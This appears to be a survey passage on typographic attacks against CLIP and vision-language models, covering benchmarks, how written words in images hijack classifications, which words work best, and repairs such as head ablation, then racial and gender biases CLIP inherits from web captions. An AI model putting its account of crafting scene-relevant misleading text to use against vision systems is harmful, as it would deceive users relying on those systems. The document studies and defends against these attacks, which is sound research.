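A model that can't read is immune to typographic attacks, and some of the most resistant models in the SCAM comparison seem unable to read. ViT-B/32 models trained on only 13 million pairs scored 73% to 76% with the writing covered and about the same with the handwritten word visible. Those trained on 128 million pairs scored around 90% in both conditions. A model of the same design trained on 13 billion pairs scored 98.9% with the writing covered, but only 79.3% with the word visible. The models trained on less data had probably not learned to read, and they were also worse at recognising objects.

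The effect of image resolution partly supports this explanation. Finer patches should make small letters easier to read. With the handwritten word, OpenAI's ViT-B/32 scored 60.8%, while OpenAI's ViT-B/16, which divides the picture into patches half as wide, scored 39.7%. Giving OpenAI's ViT-L/14 a larger input image also lowered its score, from 40.1% to 33.9%.

SigLIP does not fit this pattern. The accuracy of its ViT-B/16 model with the handwritten word rose from 81.4% to 85.7% when the images were 512 by 512 pixels instead of 224 by 224. A lack of visual detail therefore can't account for SigLIP's resistance. SigLIP could still be worse than CLIP at reading text, since Westerhoff and colleagues did not measure how well each image encoder reads.

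*Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) tests generative models on both ignoring misleading text and reading text, using the same photographs. Some questions ask which of four objects is present, with the name of a wrong option written into the picture. Others require reading text that was already there. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, which joins a CLIP image encoder to a language model, scored 93.5% on the object questions without the misleading word, 73.7% with it, and 49.5% on the reading questions.

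Waseda and colleagues then trained this model further on object questions with misleading words. It scored 98.1% on them, but its reading score dropped to 30.3%. Training on both kinds of question gave 97.9% on the object questions and 53.3% on reading. Losing the ability to read is therefore only one way for a model to become resistant. Repairs to CLIP itself mostly work by suppressing written text. One example is the method in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), developed for models that still label a cat "goose" when that word is written over it.

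### Generative models

Westerhoff and colleagues also gave the SCAM photographs to generative vision-language models. They asked the models what the picture shows, gave the object and the written word as options (a) and (b), and told them to answer with the letter only.

| Model | Writing covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA with Llama 3, 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
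| LLaVA 1.6, 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6, 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3, 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The four LLaVA models all use the same image encoder, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 with the larger input, which scores 33.9% when used alone to choose between captions. Accuracy is 51 points higher with the largest language model attached, so the encoder's output must still contain good evidence of the object, even for photographs where the caption naming the written word matches best. LLaVA has access to more of that output because it passes the language model a separate vector for each patch of the picture instead of one embedding for the whole picture.

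Larger language models generally resisted the written words better, and Westerhoff and colleagues found that they also did better on reading tests. This is further evidence that a model can read well and still resist the words. But larger models were not always more resistant. The 90-billion-parameter Llama model did worse than the 34-billion-parameter LLaVA, and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did worse than its 4-billion-parameter version, which scored 58.1%.

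In the one case the researchers tried, a LLaVA model trained with a more resistant image encoder did no better on SCAM than one with the usual encoder. By itself, the more resistant encoder loses 25 points on SCAM, compared with 65 for the usual one. The researchers kept the language model and training data the same.

Warnings in the prompt have had mixed results. Adding "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" made little difference on SCAM, but *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 did better when prompted to be unaffected by written text.

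### Newer models and better-chosen words

By 2026, some models had almost solved SCAM. In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) tested four models on SCAM's handwritten notes and on two benchmarks with more carefully chosen text. SceneTAP uses a language model to plan misleading text and where to place it so that it suits the scene. The other benchmark, from *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (2024), uses a vision-language model to write the misleading text. The question offers the true class alongside the false ones that the text promotes. The table gives accuracy with the misleading text present.

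| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | Self-generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision 8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

The questions in the three benchmarks differ, so the text accounts for only part of the difference between columns. But Lu and colleagues compared the same pictures with and without the text. On 600 pictures drawn equally from the three benchmarks, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2.5-VL averaged 88.9% on the originals and 57.1% with the misleading text. Making the text blurrier, fainter or smaller, rotating it, or changing its font raised accuracy only to 64.6%. Removing the text, garbling it or replacing it with a neutral word such as "object" raised accuracy to 86.6%. Nearly all of the loss therefore came from the text's meaning rather than from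 the part of the picture it covered.

The choice of word also helps explain why SCAM has become easy. *SceneTAP* (2024) found that misleading text works best when it is relevant to both the question and the scene, and Lu and colleagues found that relevance to the question matters most. In tests by Waseda and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scored 75.9% when the written word named something very different from the true object and 71.5% when it named something similar. Each word in SCAM is one of the two possible answers but is unrelated to the object beside it. A score of 99% on SCAM is therefore weak evidence that a model would resist a label that plausibly belongs in the scene.

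Text in a picture can also influence more recent models on questions that don't involve naming an object. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) reports that such text changes the answers of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 about whether a picture is real or AI-generated.

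## Whether following written words is an error, why it happens and what repairs achieve

These tests all count an answer as wrong if it follows the writing in an image instead of the object. In 2021, researchers disagreed about whether that fairly describes what CLIP gets wrong.

### The 2021 dispute

OpenAI presented typographic attacks under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". It said that CLIP's highest layers group a thing with its drawings, its symbols and its name. This helps the model recognise a sketch or a statue, but it can also lead the model to treat a written word as the object it names, with results that OpenAI called absurd.

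Rohin Shah, who worked at DeepMind, thought that "CLIP thinks it is looking at an iPod" was too strong a claim, and he explained why in the Alignment Newsletter. The classifier had to complete a caption with a single class name, and no name on the list meant "a Granny Smith apple with a piece of paper saying iPod". CLIP might represent the scene correctly but have no way to give that answer.

Gwern Branwen, who writes about AI, went further in a comment on the newsletter, arguing that it was generous to call these pictures attacks at all and that CLIP deserved credit for reading. Branwen linked to a Twitter thread and a video of informal tests in which better prompts removed much of the effect. Shah accepted the tests as evidence that CLIP does "know" about the apple and the paper.

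Later experiments support Shah on what the image embedding contains. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted the name of a wrong class onto ImageNet pictures and fitted linear probes to each layer of several OpenCLIP image encoders, some to predict the object and others to predict the pasted name. The object became gradually easier to predict from layer to layer, and at the last layer the probes for the pasted name were more than 99% accurate in every model. A classifier trained to detect either the object or the word can therefore do so, which means the word does not simply erase the object.

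The short candidate list can't be the whole explanation, however, because the linear probes in Goh and colleagues' tests also classified images by the writing in them, without using candidate captions.

### Whether longer captions solve the problem

*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* tested the option Shah said was missing. In its example, the word "dog" is added to a picture of a cat. Given the captions "an image of a dog" and "an image of a cat", CLIP chooses the dog caption. When the captions instead include "an image of a cat with the word 'dog' written on it", the same caption with "dog" in place of "cat", and "an image of the word dog", CLIP chooses the first, which is correct. The paper concludes that CLIP's image encoder is not at fault.

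That conclusion is stronger than the example supports. The correct caption mentions a cat and the word "dog", both of which are in the picture, while the main alternative mentions only dogs. A model that ignored word order and only checked which things were present would also choose correctly. A harder test would add "an image of a dog with the word 'cat' written on it", which has the same words with the roles reversed. CLIP does badly on other captions of that kind, such as those that swap the colours of two objects.

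This approach is also hard to apply in practice, because whoever wrote those captions already knew which word was on the note. A user who expected a note to name any one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would need a million captions to cover every pairing of object and word, and these would still omit words that aren't class names, such as "meow".

More importantly, someone who types "a photo of an iPod" normally means a music player, not an apple labelled "iPod". The classifier's answer is therefore wrong for that user, even if the embedding contains everything needed for the right one. Shah's point does change the diagnosis, because if the information is present, a repair can leave most of the image encoder alone and change only how the classifier uses its output.

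### Why training on captions teaches CLIP to read

CLIP learned to read because reading helps it match pictures with captions. Suppose a training batch contains 40 book covers. The caption "a book" would fit all of them, but the title printed on a cover usually matches only one caption. A model that can read the title gives the true caption a higher probability, which lowers the loss.

Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, measured how often captions repeat words written in their pictures. They ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion pictures from LAION-2B. About 55% of the pictures contained writing, and a third of all pictures contained at least one word that was also in the caption. Of all caption words, 15% appeared exactly in the picture, or 30% when the researchers allowed for small misreadings by the software.

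They also painted over the words that a picture shared with its caption, then used OpenAI's CLIP to measure how well the two matched. The average cosine similarity fell to 0.299, compared with 0.334 when they painted over randomly placed areas taken from the text in other pictures. At CLIP's maximum scale of 100, that difference would change even odds between two captions to about 32 to one.

LAION probably exaggerates how often web captions repeat words shown in their pictures. Its makers used OpenAI's CLIP to discard poorly matched pairs, and CLIP gives high scores to pictures that contain their own captions. In Conceptual 12M, which was assembled without CLIP, 37% of the pictures had writing and only 6% of caption words appeared exactly in the picture. Such pairs therefore occur on the web without CLIP filtering, but filtering increases their share. This fits the SCAM results, in which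 models trained on CLIP-filtered data were more easily misled by handwriting.

To test whether these pairs cause the behaviour, Lin and colleagues trained new CLIP models on different selections from LAION. Models trained only on pictures with writing were best at matching an image of a word to its spelling, but poor at ordinary recognition. Models with a ResNet-50 image encoder, trained on 12 million pairs, reached an ImageNet accuracy of 12.9% with pictures that had writing, 36.0% with a random selection and 40.9% with pictures that had no writing.

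Captions that repeat the writing in a picture seem to do more damage than the writing itself. In a smaller experiment with 3 million training pairs, a model reached 19.3% accuracy when the pictures contained writing but the captions repeated none of it, close to the 20.4% for a random selection. Accuracy fell to 1.2% when every word of the caption was visible in the picture. Caption length may explain some of that fall, since captions that appear in full in the picture tend to be short.

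### From letters to the image embedding

Goh and colleagues looked for the effect of this training in individual neurons, the units that make up a network's layers. One neuron in their CLIP model has a high value for a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider", and Spider-Man, whether in costume or drawn. They called such neurons multimodal, after human brain cells that respond to photographs, sketches and the written name of a particular person. A "finance" neuron responds to both piggy banks and a row of dollar signs, which is how pasting dollar signs on a picture of a dog could make the model classify it as a piggy bank.

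A high value in such a neuron can mean that the picture showed either the thing or its name. This makes the neurons a natural explanation for typographic attacks, but they can't be the only way that letters in an image affect the embedding. OpenAI acknowledged that a list of neurons doesn't cover everything the model can do. For example, the model often recognises San Francisco in photographs, although the researchers found no San Francisco neuron.

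Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, found evidence that CLIP responds to both the meaning and the spelling of written words. Using only the image encoder, they compared ImageNet photographs with images of the class names printed on a white background. The closest printed name was the right one for 10.6% of the photographs, far above chance, so the image encoder links words to their meanings. They also rendered 20,000 strings of random letters as images, and CLIP matched 62% of them to the right string. Because these strings have no meaning and probably never appeared in its training photographs, CLIP must have some ability to read letters that is separate from recognising the thing a word names.

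Hufe and colleagues traced how written words in a picture get into the embedding of a vision transformer. The transformer has one vector for each patch of the picture and an extra one, the class token, which becomes the image embedding at the end. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds a weighted mixture of the patches' contents to the class token.

The researchers added text to the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured what share of each head's attention to the patches fell on the text. In most heads, the text drew no extra attention, but in a few heads in the second half of the network, its share was far higher. The added word became easy to predict from the class token only after the layers that contained these heads.

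A head can have high attention to a word without passing it on, so Hufe and colleagues also changed the weights directly. Making the selected heads draw less on the patches weakened the attacks, and making them draw more strengthened the attacks. Dreyer and colleagues also found components tied to writing in vision transformers of several sizes.

### Separating reading from seeing

If reading and seeing occupy different parts of the embedding, a classifier can leave one of them out. Materzyńska and colleagues trained a matrix $W$ that turns CLIP's 512-number vectors into shorter ones, and applied it to both the picture's embedding $u$ and the caption's embedding $w_c$. The score for a class becomes

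$$s_c=\frac{(Wu)\cdot(Ww_c)}{\lVert Wu\rVert\,\lVert Ww_c\rVert}$$

They trained one such matrix to keep spelling and another to remove it, using ImageNet pictures with real words and random strings pasted on.

Reading words and recognizing objects could be separated quite cleanly. The matrix that kept spelling produced an embedding of 64 numbers, which matched images of real words to the right word 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the original embedding, but accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.2%. The matrix that removed spelling produced an embedding of 256 numbers, which matched only 1.4% of the words and raised accuracy from 49.4% to 77.2% on 180 photographs of objects with misleading notes.

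Applying the matrix lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures from 56.7% to 50.4%, even though it had been fitted to ImageNet. Accuracy fell more on other datasets. This suggests that the numbers the matrix removed also carried information about objects.

### A learned word that guards the class name

Azuma and Matsui (2023), in *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP*, changed only the captions. They inserted a learned word vector before each class name, as in "a photo of a [DP] dog". The vector is like those in CoOp, but it is meant to work with any class name and template.

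Azuma and Matsui trained it on 100 ImageNet classes, using each picture with and without a wrong name pasted on. The loss is

$$L=L_{\text{defence}}+3\,L_{\text{identity}}$$

The first term is large when the new captions misclassify the picture with the pasted name. The second term is large when the new and old captions give different class probabilities for the unaltered picture, so it discourages the prefix from changing what the class names mean.

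They compared the prefix with Materzyńska and colleagues' matrix and with PAINT, an earlier repair that shares its name with a test set. PAINT trains a copy of the image encoder on pictures with misleading words, then averages its parameters with the original encoder's. All four rows use a small CLIP model. The first column of figures averages over ten ordinary datasets, the second covers the same datasets with wrong names pasted onto the images, and the third covers three sets of real photographs with written labels.

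| Method | Ordinary pictures | Pasted words | Real labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, unchanged | 61.6% | 34.6% | 46.8% |
| Matrix that removes spelling | 49.5% | 37.4% | 63.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 55.0% |
| Learned prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 64.5% |

With the prefix, the score drops 0.6 points on ordinary pictures and rises 17.7 points on real labels. Users can keep their stored image embeddings because only the captions change.

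Changing only the captions, with the image embeddings untouched, recovered many of the right answers, and nobody had to list what the notes might say. This is the best evidence for Branwen's side of the dispute. But the change came from labelled examples of the attack, not from anything a user could have typed, and the model still misclassified over a third of the photographs with real labels.

### Switching off the heads that carry text

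Hufe and colleagues' repair, Dyslexify, stops the text-carrying heads from writing to the class token. It ranks all heads by how much of their attention falls on text, then tests them in that order, switching off each head if doing so improves accuracy on pictures with pasted words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by a full percentage point, or after ten heads in a row have brought no improvement. It switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model, and never more than about a tenth of the heads in any model.

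On real photographs with misleading notes, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model and test set. Accuracy on ordinary images mostly stayed within a point of the original, and the largest loss was 1.7 points, in classifying aircraft types.

The researchers also tried Dyslexify on a CLIP model specialised in skin lesions. On one melanoma test, pasted text reduced the model's accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify raised it to 81.4%.

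Blurring the text in a picture is much simpler than switching off heads, and it did better on pasted words. Hufe and colleagues ran text-detection software on each picture and blurred whatever it found. For the second-largest model, this raised accuracy from 46.7% to 79.6%, compared with 68.8% for Dyslexify, and it changed ordinary accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Blurring has to run on every new picture, while switching off heads is a one-time change. A user who can run this extra step has little reason to alter the model, at least for printed text that the software detects reliably.

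Liu and colleagues later found a way to identify heads that carry text without labelled pictures. They split each head's output into components and collected the pictures that activate each component most. The pictures for a component that responds to mallards resemble one another, but those for a component that responds to writing may show a perfume bottle, a book and a street sign, which have only text in common. A head is therefore likely to carry text if most of its components have dissimilar pictures.

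The table gives averages over five OpenCLIP models. The "Ordinary" column covers 100 ImageNet classes, and the other columns cover three sets of pictures with misleading words.

| Method | Ordinary | RTA-100 | Materzyńska photographs | PAINT photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% |
| Learned prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% |
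| Label-free, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 70.9% |
| Label-free, on when needed | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 68.4% |

Liu and colleagues' headline figures are an improvement of up to 46.9% and a loss of up to 1%. The improvement is in percentage points and comes from one model on the Materzyńska photographs, where the average gain was 37 points. The loss is an average over models, but the largest model lost 3.3 points.

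The last row shows a remedy for that loss, which is to switch off a head only when its output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. This cut the largest model's loss to 0.4 points. But Liu and colleagues chose the threshold using labelled pictures with misleading text, so this version is not entirely label-free.

Choosing the right heads matters in CLIP. When the researchers switched off the same number of late heads at random, average accuracy on pictures with pasted words changed by −5 to +8 points, depending on the model, and accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by 4 to 12 points.

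The method helped generative vision-language models much less. Gemma 3 gained about one point on questions with misleading text, and on the easier questions random heads worked just as well. Qwen3-VL also improved modestly, while InternVL3.5 did not change.

### Training without the writing

The other option is to remove the cause, which is text in the training images. Lin and colleagues discarded every LAION image in which their software found text, filtered the rest for quality, and trained a new CLIP model on the remaining 107 million pairs. The average cosine similarity between the model's embeddings of a word and of an image of that word was 0.16, compared with 0.32 for OpenAI's CLIP. Its ImageNet accuracy was also lower, at 52.6% compared with 63.3% for OpenAI's model.

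Most of that loss probably comes from training on about a quarter as much data, since leaving out pictures with writing raised accuracy when the number of pairs was equal. But matching CLIP's 400 million pairs would require starting from a far larger collection, and the text-recognition software would still miss some of the writing.

### When the writing is the evidence

The most direct drawback of these repairs is that the model reads less well, which accuracy on ordinary objects does not measure. Hufe and colleagues tested reading on photographs of single words and found that Dyslexify lowered accuracy by 8 to 30 points. The smallest model fell from 55.5% to 25.0% on the easier version of the test. They advise against using the repaired models for tasks where reading helps. Liu and colleagues expect a similar loss from their method but did not measure it.

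Lin and colleagues saw the same tradeoff in BLIP, a model that can answer questions about pictures. On questions that require reading, it scored 19.1% when trained only on pictures with writing and 13.7% when trained only on pictures without writing. On ordinary questions, it scored 68.9% and 71.2% respectively.

For many categories, the writing in an image is the best evidence. Two medicine bottles may differ only in their labels, a road sign may contain only words, and a small "R" on an X-ray marks the right side of the body. A model that ignored text in these cases would make the same mistake CLIP makes with the apple, using the wrong part of the picture for the user's purpose. That purpose can vary even for the same image. A pharmacist sorting bottles by drug needs the model to read the label, while a recycler sorting them by material needs it to ignore the label. The picture doesn't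 show which task the user has in mind, and the class name alone often doesn't either.

Some newer systems take the purpose into account. Lu and colleagues built a defence that edits misleading text before a generative model answers. They also tested it on 1,000 questions that can only be answered by reading the picture. They count the errors it introduces separately from those it corrects.

*Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) gives the instruction to the image encoder. The researchers wrote the name of one ImageNet class on a picture of another, and the encoder could represent either the object or the word, depending on the instruction. Instructing it to ignore the text also made it more resistant to typographic attacks, which had reduced conventional models to 48.3% accuracy on ImageNet. In ordinary CLIP, the prompt doesn't affect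 the image embedding, so users have no comparable way to specify whether the object or the word matters.

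## Social and cultural associations inherited from web data

CLIP picked up social associations in much the same way that it learned to read, which it did because captions often repeat the words shown in their pictures. If most pictures captioned "nurse" show women, a woman's presence helps to match a picture with that caption, so the vector for "nurse" comes to favour pictures of women. Someone who types "a photo of a nurse" means a profession, but the classifier also relies on the kind of person web pages tend to show in that profession.

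### How a word takes on the pictures around it

CLIP's loss shows how this happens. Let $q_{ij}$ be the probability that the model currently gives to picture $i$ as the match for caption $j$. The caption half of the loss, $L_{\text{text}}$, pushes the caption's vector in the direction

$$u_j-\sum_i q_{ij}\,u_i$$

which is towards its own picture and away from the average of the pictures the model would have guessed. Over thousands of captions about nurses, these pushes cancel only once the pictures that the model expects resemble, on average, the pictures that the web supplies. Nothing in the loss separates the uniform, which is a fair sign of the job, from the sex of the person wearing it.

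*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counted pronouns in the captions of LAION-400M, the 400-million-pair version of LAION. Among captions with a gendered pronoun, 69% of those containing "nurse" were about women, compared with 26% of those containing "CEO".

Captions often leave out who is in the picture, so Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used software to find about 200 million people in the images and label their apparent gender and race. For each of 2,261 social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", they calculated the women's share of the pictures captioned with that word that showed only men or only women. They then measured how much closer the word's vector was to pictures of women than to pictures of men in CLIP models trained on the same data. In a linear fit,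 the women's share explained 57% to 71% of the variation in this difference, depending on the test pictures.

Simple counting predicts most of a model's gender associations. The rest may come partly from indirect links, where a word picks up associations from other words that often appear beside it. Nobody retrained CLIP on altered data here, so the evidence is correlational, but CLIP's training loss gives good reason to think the relationship is causal. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions paired these roles with people who weren't White.

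Girrbach and colleagues also searched the captions for 63 crime-related words. In images whose captions contained these words, people whom the software labelled Middle Eastern were about three times as common as in the whole dataset, and people labelled Black were about one and a half times as common. People labelled White or East Asian were 22% less common. The race labels are uncertain, since two human annotators agreed with each other only slightly more than they agreed with the software.

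### The FairFace probe

OpenAI's own researchers tested CLIP for such associations by having a ViT-L/14 model classify 10,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces roughly balanced by race and gender (*Evaluating CLIP*, 2021). To 14 ordinary labels, one for men and one for women in each of seven racial categories, they added four non-human labels ("animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee" and "orangutan") and three related to crime ("thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person").

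CLIP gave a non-human label to 4.9% of the faces from FairFace. The share was about 14% for faces labelled Black in the dataset and under 8% for every other group. CLIP also gave a crime-related label to 16.5% of male faces and 9.8% of female faces.

| FairFace category | Crime label | Non-human label |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 16.4% | 14.4% |
| White | 24.9% | 5.5% |
| Indian | 24.4% | 7.6% |
| Latino | 10.8% | 3.7% |
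| Middle Eastern | 19.7% | 2.0% |
| Southeast Asian | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| East Asian | 1.3% | 0.0% |

White faces received the most crime labels, which is not what the captions in LAION-400M would suggest. A likely reason is that the competing label, such as "white man", matches even white men poorly, because writers seldom mention that someone is White. In *Markedness in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe and Caliskan (2022) tested a smaller CLIP model with the label "a photo of a person" alongside labels that named a race. The model labeled 47.9% of White faces "person", but 5% or less of Black, Indian, Latino, East Asian and Southeast Asian faces. OpenAI's list had no plain "person" label. The crime column therefore can't be used to rank how strongly CLIP associates each group with crime.

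CLIP gave crime or non-human labels most often to children, including 35.0% of faces aged 3 to 9 and 29.5% of those aged 10 to 19. When the researchers added the label "child" and reran the test, the share fell to 4.3% for the younger group and 14.7% for the older one. It fell by one percentage point or less for every group over 30.

Adding the caption changed the results without changing the model. The new caption outscored the others for most of the young faces, which had previously been classified using labels meant for men and women. The harm therefore depended on the list of labels as well as the model, and a developer who doesn't think to include "child" gets the worse classifier with no warning. *Evaluating CLIP* calls the choice of labels "class design" and points out that CLIP lets any developer make it.

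The label list doesn't fully explain these results. All the adult faces had a suitable label available, and with the same captions CLIP assigned a non-human label to 14.4% of Black faces and no East Asian ones. That difference comes from the embeddings. Ordinary accuracy figures didn't reveal it, because CLIP classified gender correctly for more than 95% of FairFace's pictures in every racial category. The crime labels have another problem. A face doesn't show whether someone is a thief, so no model could apply that category correctly, however good its training data.

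### Members of Congress and region neurons

The same team tested CLIP on official portraits of members of the US Congress, and it identified gender perfectly. With a list of 300 occupations and a threshold of 4%, the top labels for both sexes were sensible, such as "lawmaker" and "legislator". At a threshold of 0.5%, "nanny" and "housekeeper" began to appear for women and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. Most users would never see labels ranked that low, but someone who tags photographs with every label above a cut-off would see them.

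A second list combined all the labels that image-recognition services from Google, Amazon and Microsoft had returned for the same portraits. From this list, CLIP attached words about hair and appearance more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" more often to men. The only four occupations it attached more often to women were "judge" and three names for a newsreader.

Some of these associations are visible inside the image encoder. OpenAI found neurons that respond to both a thing and its name, including a "Middle East" neuron associated with terrorism, an "immigration" neuron that responds to Latin America, and one that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas. The last neuron closely fits the FairFace result, but OpenAI examined a different CLIP model from the one tested on FairFace and did not show that this neuron caused any of the labels.

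### Wider audits of the model

Testing seven hand-picked insults can reveal only the associations the testers had in mind. Hamidieh and colleagues compiled 374 words on subjects such as crime, health, religion and work, put each into a caption, and retrieved the 100 closest faces from FairFace. CLIP returned mostly Middle Eastern men for "terrorist", and more than half of the faces OpenCLIP returned for "homemaker" were Indian women. Gender skew was greatest for occupations, and racial skew for religion, politics and education.

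Looking only at the top 100 magnifies differences between groups. Suppose roughly 87,000 faces are split evenly between two groups, each group's similarity to some word follows a bell curve, and the averages differ by half a standard deviation. About 85 of the top 100 faces would come from the higher-scoring group, although the two distributions mostly overlap. Counting the top 100 is the right measure for someone running an image search, but it overstates how differently the model scores typical faces. For "terrorist", the difference is large even between averages, since the average Middle Eastern face in OpenCLIP scored more than one standard deviation above the rest.

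In their study of markedness, Wolfe and Caliskan also found that CLIP treats some ages and genders as defaults. It ranked "a photo of a person" above the age labels for 59.0% of faces of people in their thirties but only 6.7% of those over 70, and above the gender labels for 26.7% of men and 15.2% of women. In *Evidence for Hypodescent in Visual Semantic AI*, Wolfe, Banaji and Caliskan (2022) found that CLIP tends to label people of mixed ancestry with the minority group. They attribute this to the American racial hierarchy reflected in English-language text. These findings matter when "person" is used as a candidate label and expected to cover everyone equally.

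### Whether more data helps

The captions give little reason to expect stereotypes to fade as datasets grow. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) compared LAION-400M with the two-billion-pair LAION-2B-en and found more hateful text in the larger set. The Mozilla Foundation, where one of the researchers was a fellow, put the rise at nearly 12%.

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 OpenCLIP models trained on either LAION-400M or the larger LAION-2B. They used portraits of 597 volunteers with neutral expressions and identical grey T-shirts. The models had to choose between "human being" and the seven offensive labels OpenAI had used. In the large ViT-L/14 models, moving to the larger dataset raised the probability of "criminal" by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller ViT-B models, the probability fell by 20%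 for Black men and 47% for Latino men.

The ViT-L/14 models classified 77% of Black faces, 71% of Latino faces, 61% of White faces and 28% of Asian faces as criminal. The test itself must account for part of these high rates. Few people caption a portrait "a photo of a human being", and a blank face above a plain grey T-shirt may resemble a police photograph. Neither point explains the differences between groups, since everyone wore the same shirt. Birhane and colleagues concede that another choice of labels or template could reverse their results, but argue that the ordinary choices should not have produced such results.

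*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) shows how much the set-up matters. The study tested OpenCLIP models of the same design and training data on FairFace with different captions, and the ViT-L/14 models gave only 3% of faces a crime label. It compared groups by relative gap: if 12% of one group and 8% of another receive a label, the gap is 0.5. With the larger dataset, the ViT-L/14 model's gender gap rose from 2.18 to 2.65 and its average racial gap from 2.76 to 4.02. But on a second set of photographs, the gender gap fell from 3.10 to 1.24.

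Al Sahili and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than its size, and that replacing OpenAI's private data with LAION makes models fairer by gender but less fair by race. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second doesn't match their own figures for the large models on FairFace's crime test, where the gender gap rose from 0.23 to 2.18 with LAION and the racial gap fell from 5.28 to 2.76. Such gaps are unstable when few faces receive the label, so they are a poor basis for choosing a model.

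Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, a much larger comparison that applied 26 association tests to 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. The choice of dataset predicted bias best, and the architecture made very little difference. More accurate models were often more biased, with correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, as one would expect if accuracy and stereotypes both come from learning the captions well.

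### Countries and languages

Many developers have kept only pairs with English captions, which also changes what the pictures show. *No Filter* (2024) compares models trained on English-only data with models trained on pairs from the whole web. The English-only models did better on ImageNet and COCO but worse on all four tests of geographic variety, including Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world. The drop was mostly on pictures from poorer and non-Western households.

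A model trained on the worldwide data with the captions translated into English also beat the English-only model on all four tests. Both models learned from English captions, so the benefit must come largely from the extra pictures. A user who types "a photo of a stove" probably means any stove. An English-only model has mostly seen stoves from English-language websites, which helps its score on ImageNet because the photographs there are Western.

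Including more languages in a dataset doesn't necessarily make the people in it more demographically balanced. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, analysed 79,902 faces from the English and multilingual parts of LAION-5B. In both parts, software classified 50% to 60% of the faces as White, most as male, and most as aged 20 to 39. The multilingual part had somewhat more racial variety and more older people, but a larger majority of men. Angry expressions were associated with men and happy ones with women.

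SigLIP 2, a recent multilingual model, was trained with measures against bias in its data. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested it and three other multilingual models in ten languages, and all four had a stronger gender skew than their English-only baselines. SigLIP 2 did reduce the skew in words for warmth and assertiveness, but it kept the crime associations of English and strengthened them in languages with few captions, such as Xhosa.

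English gender stereotypes carried over into languages that don't mark gender, apparently because SigLIP 2 processes every language with the same text encoder. Models whose encoders were only loosely connected largely avoided this. The audit did not include MetaCLIP 2, which Meta trained on captions from around the world, whereas the first MetaCLIP used English captions. Meta reported that adding languages slightly improved its largest model's performance on ImageNet, so the trade-off in *No Filter* may not be permanent.

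### When an association is an error

One can argue that the model has made no mistake, because its associations accurately record which pictures and words went together in its training data. These associations can also be informative about the world. Wolfe and Caliskan (2022), in *American == White in Multimodal Language-and-Image AI*, ranked standardised portraits by how well they matched the prompt "a photo of someone who lives in the state of" followed by the name of each US state. The racial make-up of CLIP's top choices tracked the census well, explaining up to 74% of the variation. They also cite an earlier result for word vectors, in which a profession's association with women correlated at 0.88 with the share of women who worked in it. On this view, correcting the vectors would replace a record of the data with somebody's preferences.

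The same study also found that the models tended to overestimate the Black, Asian and Latino population of a state, probably because people mention where someone lives, or what race they are, when they find it notable. All three models tested linked words such as "we" and "our" more closely to White faces than to Asian ones. When asked whether the person in a portrait was American, BLIP output "yes" for 97% of White people and 3% of Asian people. Captions about crime can also pass on racial injustice, even when they report convictions accurately. Birhane and colleagues cite US research in which innocent Black people were seven and a half times as likely as White people to be convicted of murder.

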